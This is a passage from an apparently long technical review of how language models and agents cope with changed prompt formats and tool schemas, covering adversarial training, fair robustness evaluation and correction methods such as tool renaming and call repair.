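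The penalty directly reduces only the distance for the trained attack. With *M* = 1 and distances of 0.5 for the trained attack and 3 for the unseen one, the bound is 3.5 plus *D*. Cutting the trained attack's distance to 0.1 lowers the bound only to 3.1 plus *D*, unless the unseen attack's distance shrinks as well. In images it often does, because all these attacks make small changes to the same pixels. The penalty raised accuracy on the union of these attacks from 3.16% to 18.01%. Dai and colleagues also found that penalising the response to random noise during initial training, with no attacker involved, improved protection against unseen attacks.

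On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the penalty raised accuracy on a union of twelve attack types from 0.10% to only 5.94%. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, it generally did not help when the researchers fine-tuned classifiers on new attacks. The nearest equivalent for prompt formats is a consistency term, and the one Sadrieh tested did not carry over to new templates. Two prompt templates may share no small changes, so smoothing a model's response to one need not affect its response to the other.

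Training against several attackers is another way to widen coverage. Vinitsky and colleagues trained robots against three attackers, and the robots also withstood attackers from other training runs. But all of these attackers pushed on the robots in the same way, so they were new examples of a kind of attack already used in training.

A developer can fine-tune a model on a new kind of change that appears after training, but has to keep training it on the old ones too. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier only on warping, its accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.70% to 45.45%. With the penalty in both stages of training, it fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. Mixing earlier attacks back into the training data, in proportion to how often the classifier failed on each, also helped. The same precaution makes sense for tool schemas. When Liu, Tan and colleagues used supervised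 training on schema discovery alone, success on that schema rose from 7% to 74%, but success on the original schema fell by 16 points.

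## How can robustness to format changes be tested fairly?

A model may do well against its training attacker because the model is robust, because the attacker is weak, or because the model has learned that attacker's patterns, and the training score doesn't show which. For example, if a script always names the merged thermostat tool "execute", a model can earn full reward by looking for that word, and it will fail once a supplier names the tool "dispatch".

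A fairer test uses format changes and an attacker that the model has never met. For the thermostat model, it could go as follows:

1. Sort the format changes by kind, and assign each kind to training, tuning or the final test. Keep the requests separate too.
2. Train the model, using only the tuning changes to choose settings such as the learning rate.
3. Freeze the model and train a new attacker against it. Do the same, with the same computing budget, for every other model in the comparison, including one without robustness training.
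4. Check that the original answer is still correct for each change that caused a failure.
5. Rerun the unchanged requests as many times as the changed ones, to see how many answers flip by chance.
6. Report clean, average and worst-case results together, along with the share of requests that the model solves in every format.

### Which changes to hold out

The easiest split assigns individual formats to training or testing. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes such a test on RTE, a dataset that asks whether one statement follows from another, with five prompt formats for training and five others for testing. On this and three related datasets, answers in the unfamiliar formats generally became more accurate and consistent as the number of training formats grew. But the training and test formats come from the same collection, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of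 change. In the experiments on tool schemas, training helped far more with new combinations of trained changes than with unfamiliar structures, and a random split would have hidden that difference.

The held-out kinds of format change also have to be hard for the untrained model, or training can't improve its results on them. For Qwen3-4B, that rules out reordered arguments and leaves merged tools, transactions and schema discovery. A designer could train on one of these, tune on another and test on the third, then repeat the experiment with the roles swapped. Transactions and schema discovery require similar skills, though, so success on one after training on the other is weaker evidence of transfer.

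Test requests also need to be kept separate from training requests. Liu, Tan and colleagues discarded any training request whose domain and correct calls matched those of a test request, and Zhou and colleagues kept their 199 test tasks out of the training data.

### Tuning without using up the test

Suppose a designer trains 20 versions of a model that are all equally robust, and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 3.7 points above the true level on average. If the designer reports that score, the model looks more robust than it is. Testing the chosen version on a second set of format changes, used only once, removes this bias. For this reason, Vinitsky and colleagues kept a validation set and a final test set for their robots.

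The format changes used for tuning should also be unfamiliar to the model. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested a consistency penalty on the Llama models, and it lost its advantage on new tasks. A designer who had tuned for consistency on familiar tasks would still have chosen it.

### A new attacker for every model

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested whether the same attackers can be used on several models. They worked with simulated robots whose sensor readings an attacker can shift slightly. In one type of attack, a network picks a harmful action at each step, and a gradient calculation then finds a shift in the readings that pushes the robot towards that action. They trained this attacker with 432 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, against six defences.

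For each defence, they listed the 5% of settings (about 22 of 432) that lowered the robot's reward the most. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 22 that share four settings have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The strongest settings barely overlapped between defences, even though all 432 attackers used the same method. A tester who tunes an attacker against one defence and reuses its settings on a second can therefore badly overestimate the second defence's robustness.

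Andam and colleagues then tested each robot against 2,328 attackers of three types, whereas earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. The table gives rewards for HalfCheetah.

| Training | No attack | Strongest attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Learned attacker (ATLA) | 5,401 | 343 |
| ATLA with an attacker that picks actions | 4,294 | 1,934 |
| Separate network that estimates the worst case (WocaR-RL) | 5,666 | −89 |
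| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| Upper bound on the loss under attack (Radial) | 4,054 | 4,028 |
| Reweighted ordinary episodes (Advis) | 4,781 | 4,111 |

The two methods with the highest rewards without an attack had the lowest rewards under attack. Advis, the paper's own method, estimates the reward under attack without training an attacker. It collects ordinary episodes and gives more weight to those that a robot misled by false readings would be more likely to produce.

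Some of these gaps may have other causes. ATLA alone kept a reward of 2,170 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but Andam and colleagues trained every robot for only 2 million steps and used a newer simulator. They also chose each method's final settings using the same full set of attackers they reported results for. The rewards under attack are therefore probably a little too high, especially for methods with many settings.

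Attacking the six methods took about 8,292 processor-hours for each type of robot. A random search over attacker settings takes less compute. With up to 56 random settings, it never found a stronger attack than the full grid of settings did, but it came closer as the number of random settings grew.

Nobody seems to have repeated the overlap measurement on language models. The result may well hold, since the most harmful schema already differs from one model to the next. A tester can run every schema in a fixed list of 32. Tool names and descriptions have too many possible versions for that, so the tester needs an attacker tuned to each model.

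### Checking the failures

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows another way a stored set of changes can be unfair. The paper tested models that return a choice, a probability or a score instead of written text. It made 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 inputs by adding typos, replacing or rephrasing words, inserting sentences and adjusting sensor values. It built these alterations against a model called Jev, then gave the same versions to five other models.

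Two other language models checked the alterations by answering each altered input without seeing the original answer. An alteration passed only if both models gave the original answer. The table covers only inputs that the tested model had answered correctly before alteration, and shows the percentage on which at least one alteration caused an error.

| Model | All alterations | Only those that passed the check |
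|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7 | 36.6 |
| KEV | 49.1 | 20.0 |
| AutoTrust | 48.8 | 12.5 |
| OpenJEV | 45.4 | 12.8 |
| Bosun | 38.9 | 22.5 |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9 | 19.5 |

Jev looks the least robust, but the comparison is biased against it because the search for damaging alterations used Jev's own outputs. The check also changes the order of the other five models. Bosun has the lowest error rate of the six before the check and the second highest after it.

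The check discards valid alterations that happen to fool one of the two checking models, and it can pass an alteration that changes the meaning but not the answer. For rule-based changes to a tool schema, replaying the correct calls is more reliable.

### Average, worst case and single answers

Suppose two models each handle five thermostat requests in four formats. Model A gets requests 1 to 4 right in every format and request 5 wrong in every format. Model B gives these answers:

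| Request | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Both models score 80% in every format. The usual measures cannot separate them:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over formats | 80% | 80% |
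| Score in the worst format | 80% | 80% |
| Requests solved in every format | 80% | 20% |
| Requests whose result depends on the format | 0% | 80% |

If a supplier switches from format 1 to format 2, nothing changes for model A's users. With model B, request 1 starts working and request 2 stops. The per-example variance that Sadrieh measured also reflects these changes in individual results. The share of requests solved in every format matches the worst-case objective in training and is the stricter of the two worst-case figures.

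The drawback of this strictness is that the figure falls as the tester tries more formats, even if format has no effect. Suppose a model samples its answers at random and solves a request 90% of the time in any format. Over eight attempts, it will fail at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A tester who tried eight formats once each might blame format for all of those failures. Lan and colleagues therefore reran every unchanged input on Jev eight times, close to their average of 7.6 alterations per input. In all 16 groups of tasks, the alterations caused errors on more inputs than the reruns did, before the validity check. They also report the share of individual alterations that cause an error, which is 20% for model B and does not grow with the number of attempts.

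Averages can also hide rare failures. In one comparison by Andam and colleagues, the robot with the best mean and median reward over 432 attackers collapsed under some of them, while another robot never did. They recommend conditional value at risk, which is the average result over the strongest attacks, with the tester choosing what share of all attacks to include. With 32 schemas and a share of one eighth, it would be the average over the four worst schemas. The choice of share can change which method wins. On the Walker2d robot, Advis beat the smoothness penalty over the strongest 2% of attacks, but the penalty won when the average included more attacks.

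### AgentPerturb

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 50 longer office tasks. Half came from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and half from Toolathlon, which covers work across software applications. Each perturbation changes one of four targets: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool contract (the tools' names, descriptions and arguments). It removes information, adds irrelevant information or introduces errors. The four targets and three kinds of change combine into twelve families, and each task has one altered version in each family.

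The comparison between original and altered tasks is well controlled. A language model writes each alteration, and a separate one checks that only the chosen target has changed and that the task has the same goal, is still solvable and still runs. If an alteration removes something essential, a simulated user will supply it when the agent asks. Both versions of the task use the same agent software and grader.

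Every model did worse on the altered tasks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4%. Clean scores did not predict these losses well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents, 88.0, and fell to 47.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. The models' robustness ranking on one benchmark also had almost no relation to their ranking on the other.

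Much of this is not sensitivity to format, because the four families that remove information change the content by design. In one task, the alteration deleted a company's trading multiple of 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation. The correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars, but the agent answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097. The agent never asked for the missing number or found it in the slides, where it appeared twice.

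Many of the errors also falsify information, for example by reversing "test before merge". Even the renamed tools change more than the format. In one example, the agent sees a tool called "search-code", but the server accepts only "search_code". A pure renaming would include an adapter that makes the new name work.

The families that add information are the closest to format changes because they keep all the original facts, but some of them add tools that do not exist. Adding a fake tool lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success by only 4.3 points, while replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered it by 21.1. These figures are rough because they come from 23 and 19 altered tasks, respectively. Each model also attempted each task only once, and the original tasks were not rerun, so it is unclear how much of any one model's loss is due to chance.

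A fair comparison uses the same software and grader on both sides. When Liu, Tan and colleagues tested their trained Qwen3-4B on simulated airline and retail services, the model also played the customer and judged some of the results. Its score with the original tools rose by 0.12 and 0.08 on these two services but fell on the other three benchmarks. Some of its large gain on merged retail tools may therefore come from a change in the simulated customer or the judge.

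### How many queries a test needs

Running all 2,748 requests on 32 schemas takes 87,936 attempts for each model. Liu, Tan and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to estimate which schemas are hard for a model. They ranked the schemas by each estimate and compared the ranking with the one from the full test. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over nine models. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

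| Estimate for each schema | Correlation with the full test |
|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to correct calls, 36 simple instructions | 0.52 |
| Share of 36 simple instructions carried out without a rejected call | 0.57 |
| 36 real requests | 0.72 |
| 100 real requests | 0.81 |
| 800 real requests | 0.92 |

The simple instructions come from the schema itself and ask for one action each. Real requests work better than the same number of simple instructions, because how a model handles isolated calls doesn't reliably predict how it handles whole tasks. Six of the seven older models followed the schema-discovery protocol on at least 67% of isolated instructions but completed only 3% to 29% of real requests. With transactions, by contrast, Qwen2.5-32B failed almost every isolated instruction but completed 77% of requests.

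A hundred requests are enough for a rough ranking, but not for a precise worst-case score. At a true success rate of 77%, a sample of 100 has a standard error of about 4 points. If all 32 schemas were equally hard and the tester drew a separate sample for each, the lowest score would still average about 68%. A safer method is to use the small samples to find the few worst schemas, then test those again on new requests. Detecting small differences takes many more tasks, as the wide confidence intervals reported by Zhou and colleagues show. Extra requests also don't reduce variation between training runs, which can be large.

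Training can make the quick estimates of schema difficulty useless. After GRPO training on seven schemas, Qwen3-4B carried out nearly every isolated instruction on real benchmarks, leaving too few failures to tell the schemas apart. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the probability it gave to correct calls was negatively correlated with its success (−0.54), so the schemas that looked easiest by this measure tended to be the hardest. A sample of 36 real tasks still ranked the schemas well, with an average correlation of 0.84.

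## Can the format be corrected before it reaches the model?

The format can often be corrected before it reaches the model if someone knows what changed. The adapter that translates calls back into the original tool schema during training can also run after deployment. If a supplier moves the thermostat function into a merged tool called "execute", a short program can keep showing the model the old "set_thermostat" and rewrite each call into the new format before sending it on. The model doesn't need to be robust to the new format because it never receives it.

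Converting the format by rule takes almost no computing time and loses nothing if the rule is right. But someone has to write a rule for each change, so when a supplier changes a tool without notice, no rule exists at first. The rules must also cover changes to default settings. When GitHub's tool began to create private repositories instead of public ones, a rule would have had to add the old setting, public, to every call that didn't specify one.

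Rules can also clean up a model's output. *PromptPort* (2026) describes a library that strips code fences, finds the most plausible JSON in the text, repairs commas and quotation marks, and adds missing fields with empty values. This recovers 6 to 8 points of F1 on average, and it would probably have repaired many of the answers that Phi-4 wrapped in code fences in Mehta's test. But it can't correct a wrong value, and if it fills in a missing temperature with an empty value, the resulting thermostat call is valid JSON but unusable.

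Another option is to convert every input to whichever format the model handles best. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tries this for workflows that process documents, using a calibration set to find the best format. The best format may change when developers update the model or the workflow, so they would have to repeat the calibration.

### Renaming tools to suit the model

Small models often call a plausible tool that isn't on the list. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, attribute this to naming habits from pretraining, and they rename the tools to match those habits. Their method, PA-Tool, works as follows:

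1. The model reads a tool's description and proposes 32 names for it.
2. A program counts, for each name, how many of the other proposals have nearly the same spelling. The limit is a number of single-character edits equal to a fifth of the longest proposal's length.
3. The name with the most near neighbours replaces the original, and a dictionary translates calls back.

If the longest proposal has 20 characters, the limit is four edits. The names "set_zone_temperature" and "set_room_temperature" are three edits apart, so each counts towards the other's score, while "adjust_heating" counts towards neither score.

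On RoTBench, a tool-use test with 105 cases, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool 58.1% of the time with the original names and 68.6% with the names PA-Tool generated. Typos in the original names lowered its score to 37.1%, and reversed or random names lowered it to 31.9%. PA-Tool uses only the tools' descriptions, so it generates the same names however the original names were scrambled. It can therefore correct for a renaming that nobody recorded, as long as the descriptions are still accurate.

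Renaming a whole benchmark's tools took 8 to 16 seconds. The benefit was smaller in longer tasks, where Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate in a simulated shop rose only from 9.7% to 11.1%. Larger models also gained less on average. On RoTBench, renaming lowered the rate at which Llama-3.3-70B chose the right tool from 75.2% to 74.3% for single requests, but raised it from 60.0% to 64.3% when earlier turns of a conversation came first. Since Liu, Tan and colleagues found that opaque names badly hurt only one of their models, renaming mostly fixes a weakness of small, older models, and it doesn't address merged tools.

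Software can also force the model to write a name from the list, though it may be the wrong one. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%, far more than renaming did. But on a test where no tool fitted the request, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, even though "None" was one of the permitted answers.

### Varying the examples in the prompt

A prompt can explain the new convention, as Liu, Tan and colleagues did with their added sentence for schema discovery, but only if its writer knows the convention. Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, tried a method that doesn't require this knowledge, called Mixture of Formats. Instead of presenting all the worked examples in one format, as an ordinary prompt does, it presents each of five examples in a different format and has the model rewrite each one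 in yet another. The idea comes from computer vision, where training on varied styles discourages a model from linking a style to an answer. Mixture of Formats varies the styles in the prompt instead, without changing the model's parameters.

They tested four models on 16 datasets, with 1,000 samples from each dataset and ten versions of each kind of prompt. The table shows Llama-3-70B's accuracy in per cent on six of the datasets, with the worst and best versions.

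| Dataset | Ordinary prompts | Gap | Mixed formats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 280 | 81.1–86.0 | 4.9 | 88.0–90.0 | 2.0 |
| Task 317 | 13.9–22.9 | 9.0 | 71.2–79.5 | 8.3 |
| Task 1347 | 24.8–52.4 | 27.6 | 46.4–53.5 | 7.1 |
| Task 1612 | 62.4–83.9 | 21.5 | 78.7–85.1 | 6.4 |
| Task 1502 | 44.3–66.6 | 22.3 | 47.9–63.9 | 16.0 |
| Task 161 | 47.2–50.7 | 3.5 | 47.5–51.2 | 3.7 |

The worst version's score improved on all six datasets. With Llama-2-13B, the gap on task 280 shrank by 46%. Ordinary prompts did better in a few cases, including task 190 with Llama-3-70B and task 320 with Falcon-11B. Ngweta and colleagues could not explain why.

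The jump of more than 50 points on task 317 is too large to result from punctuation. Perhaps the mixed prompt showed the model how to write an answer that the scoring program would accept. The method also changes both the variety of the examples and the rewriting, so either could be responsible for the gains.

### Checking a call and repairing it

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* corrects the model's function call rather than its input. The paper covers three kinds of drift, and the last column of the table shows how much accuracy Qwen3.5-9B lost to each on 300 requests from DICE-BENCH, a set of conversations among several people.

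| Kind of drift | Thermostat example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The documentation gains an old example that calls the temperature "temp" | 1.3 points |
| Schema | The argument "temperature" becomes "target_temp" | 0.7 points |
| Candidate set | A second tool with a similar description joins the list | 4.7 points |

All three together cost 5.0 points, so nearly all the damage came from the extra tool. The repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, has four steps:

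1. The model writes a call using the changed interface.
2. A program checks the tool name, the required arguments and the structure. A call that passes goes ahead unaltered.
3. If the tool name is missing, the model chooses again from the tools it can see.
4. The model receives the request, its invalid call, a list of the errors and a compact card with the tool's current name, description and arguments. It then has one chance to correct the call.

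The next table compares this with simpler second attempts. It gives Qwen3.5-9B's percentage accuracy on the same 300 requests and on 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where the drift was stronger and included three extra tools.

| After the first call | DICE-BENCH | Berkeley leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3 | 59.0 |
| Repeat the same prompt | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Report an error and list the tool names | 75.3 | 62.5 |
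| Validate and repair | 81.3 | 79.5 |

Little of the gain comes from the second attempt alone, because the model needs to know what was wrong with its call. In the main runs, repair recovered 19 of the 22 DICE-BENCH requests that drift had broken and 33 of the 45 on the leaderboard, and it broke no correct requests. However, the overall rise in accuracy overstates the recovery from drift, because 22 of the 74 corrected requests had also failed with the original interface.

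Of the 67 requests that drift broke, 65 ended in an invalid or incomplete call. Valid calls to the wrong tool, which a schema check would miss, were therefore rarer than one might expect when an extra tool is added. Among all 169 failures under drift, including requests the model had never handled correctly, 33 passed the check. The check would also pass a Celsius value sent to a Fahrenheit thermostat.

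The method depends on the model naming a tool. Llama-4-Scout often left the name out, and choosing again did not help in 43 cases. Repair recovered only one of the 11 leaderboard requests that drift had broken for Llama-4-Scout, and its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 66.5%. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 63.5% to 84.5% on the same test. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points to drift and regained 2.0, a change small enough to be due to chance.

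Repair also takes time and computation. It ran on 16% of DICE-BENCH requests, increasing the number of tokens by 33%, and on 32% of leaderboard requests, increasing the number by 47%. A repair took 13 seconds on average, which added about 3.5 seconds per request in a run where 27% of calls needed one.

Putting the compact card in the first prompt might avoid much of this. With the card and no repair, leaderboard accuracy was 81.0%, slightly above the 79.5% for the full method in the same experiments. However, those experiments gave the repair step the correct tool. If the card also described only that tool, it revealed part of the answer.

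The researchers designed the drift themselves, then compared it with 11 entries in the change logs of Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched the researchers' description or schema changes, and three resembled their extra tools. The other two were larger restructurings that the method doesn't cover. The researchers therefore didn't test merging a whole domain's tools, which did so much damage in the tests by Liu, Tan and colleagues.

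### Asking in several formats

A program can also put the same question in several formats and combine the answers. *Mind Your Format* (2024) averages the model's answer probabilities over several templates. This raised accuracy for every model tested, but a small set of templates could be less accurate than a single template if the set included a poor one.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with others, including training, on eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It measured the gap between the best and worst of ten formats.

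| Method | Models with a significantly smaller gap | Accuracy compared with ordinary prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all eight |
| Averaging over templates | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| LoRA training on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Batch calibration corrects a format's bias towards particular answers. It takes each answer's log-probability on an input and subtracts that answer's average over a batch of inputs. Suppose a format biases a model towards "yes", with averages of −0.4 for "yes" and −1.4 for "no". On one input the model gives "yes" −0.6 and "no" −1.0, so it would answer "yes" without calibration. After subtraction the scores are −0.2 and +0.4, and the answer becomes "no".

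Batch calibration assumes that the model's lean toward one answer comes from the format. If 90% of the correct answers really are "yes", subtracting that lean introduces errors. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct 90% of the time, batch calibration's performance fell more than that of any other method. It also works only when the possible answers are known in advance, so it can't be used for most tool calls.

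For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers replaced averaging with a majority vote, which needs no access to probabilities and is less sensitive to one bad template. On ten tasks, the average gap fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3, with almost no change in accuracy. These gaps were already small, and each extra format requires another query. For tools, the program would also have to translate the calls into a common schema and take the vote before executing any of them. Otherwise, it might repeat an action, such as setting a thermostat, once for each format.

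Training did poorly in this comparison. It widened the gap on one model and had no clear effect on six. Most of its gain in accuracy also depended on training data from the same tasks, and when the data came from other tasks, accuracy was lower than with ordinary prompting. But the comparison tested only small changes to punctuation, spacing and numbering, and the training used only LoRA. Training with GRPO produced far larger gains on tool schemas that models could barely use.

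### Correction or training

Sadrieh points out that corrections at the time of use must run on every request, and that the sensitivity returns when someone removes them. Training does the work before deployment instead. As an invented example, suppose training on a new format takes as much computation as a million ordinary requests. If the alternative is a repair step that adds 47% to the computation for each request, training would use less computation in total after about 2.1 million requests. If the alternative is a conversion rule that takes almost no computation, training might never use less. A new kind of change can also require another round of training.

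A rule is the better choice when a program can recognise and reverse the format change. Training makes more sense when formats vary too much for anyone to write the rules, or when the model has to work in software that its developer doesn't control. In either case, validation is suited to occasional malformed calls.

None of the corrections to the output can give the model good judgement about what to do next. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks with 13 tools, then merged these into five for the test. One version of the model had detailed tool descriptions, a list of the tools it could use at each step, and a note of what it was carrying. With the merged tools, 95.7% of its calls were well formed, but the simulator rejected 34.9% of those because the action was impossible at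 that moment. Its success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. A schema check would have passed all the rejected calls. Converting the input back to the 13 original tools would have avoided the whole loss, but not the mistakes the model already made with those tools.

### Using both

Lee and colleagues combined renaming with ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,500 demonstrations from MetaTool, a test of how well models choose tools, and then applied PA-Tool. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two kinds of MetaTool request and on RoTBench, whose tools were not in the training data.

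| Method | Tool for a user's situation | Several tools at once | RoTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.1 | 79.8 | 58.1 |
| Renaming | 75.9 | 89.9 | 68.6 |
| Training | 77.6 | 82.8 | 61.0 |
| Both | 80.8 | 89.9 | 65.7 |

Combining renaming with training did better than training alone in all three columns, but it did better than renaming alone only in the first, and it was less accurate than renaming alone on the unfamiliar tools. The demonstrations did not vary the tools' format, so the experiment doesn't show how renaming would combine with training against an attacker.

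Kim and colleagues also found that the detailed descriptions and hints helped more when the model had them throughout GRPO training. With the original tools, that model succeeded 22.5 percentage points more often than one that received them only afterwards. In a smaller model trained with a related algorithm, training with the hints for a further 20% of the training budget raised success from 67.6% to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below training with them from the start. The hints contain information that a format correction would not add, and the list of usable tools came directly from the simulator. Still, a developer who plans to give a model tool cards or error messages has good reason to include them during training.
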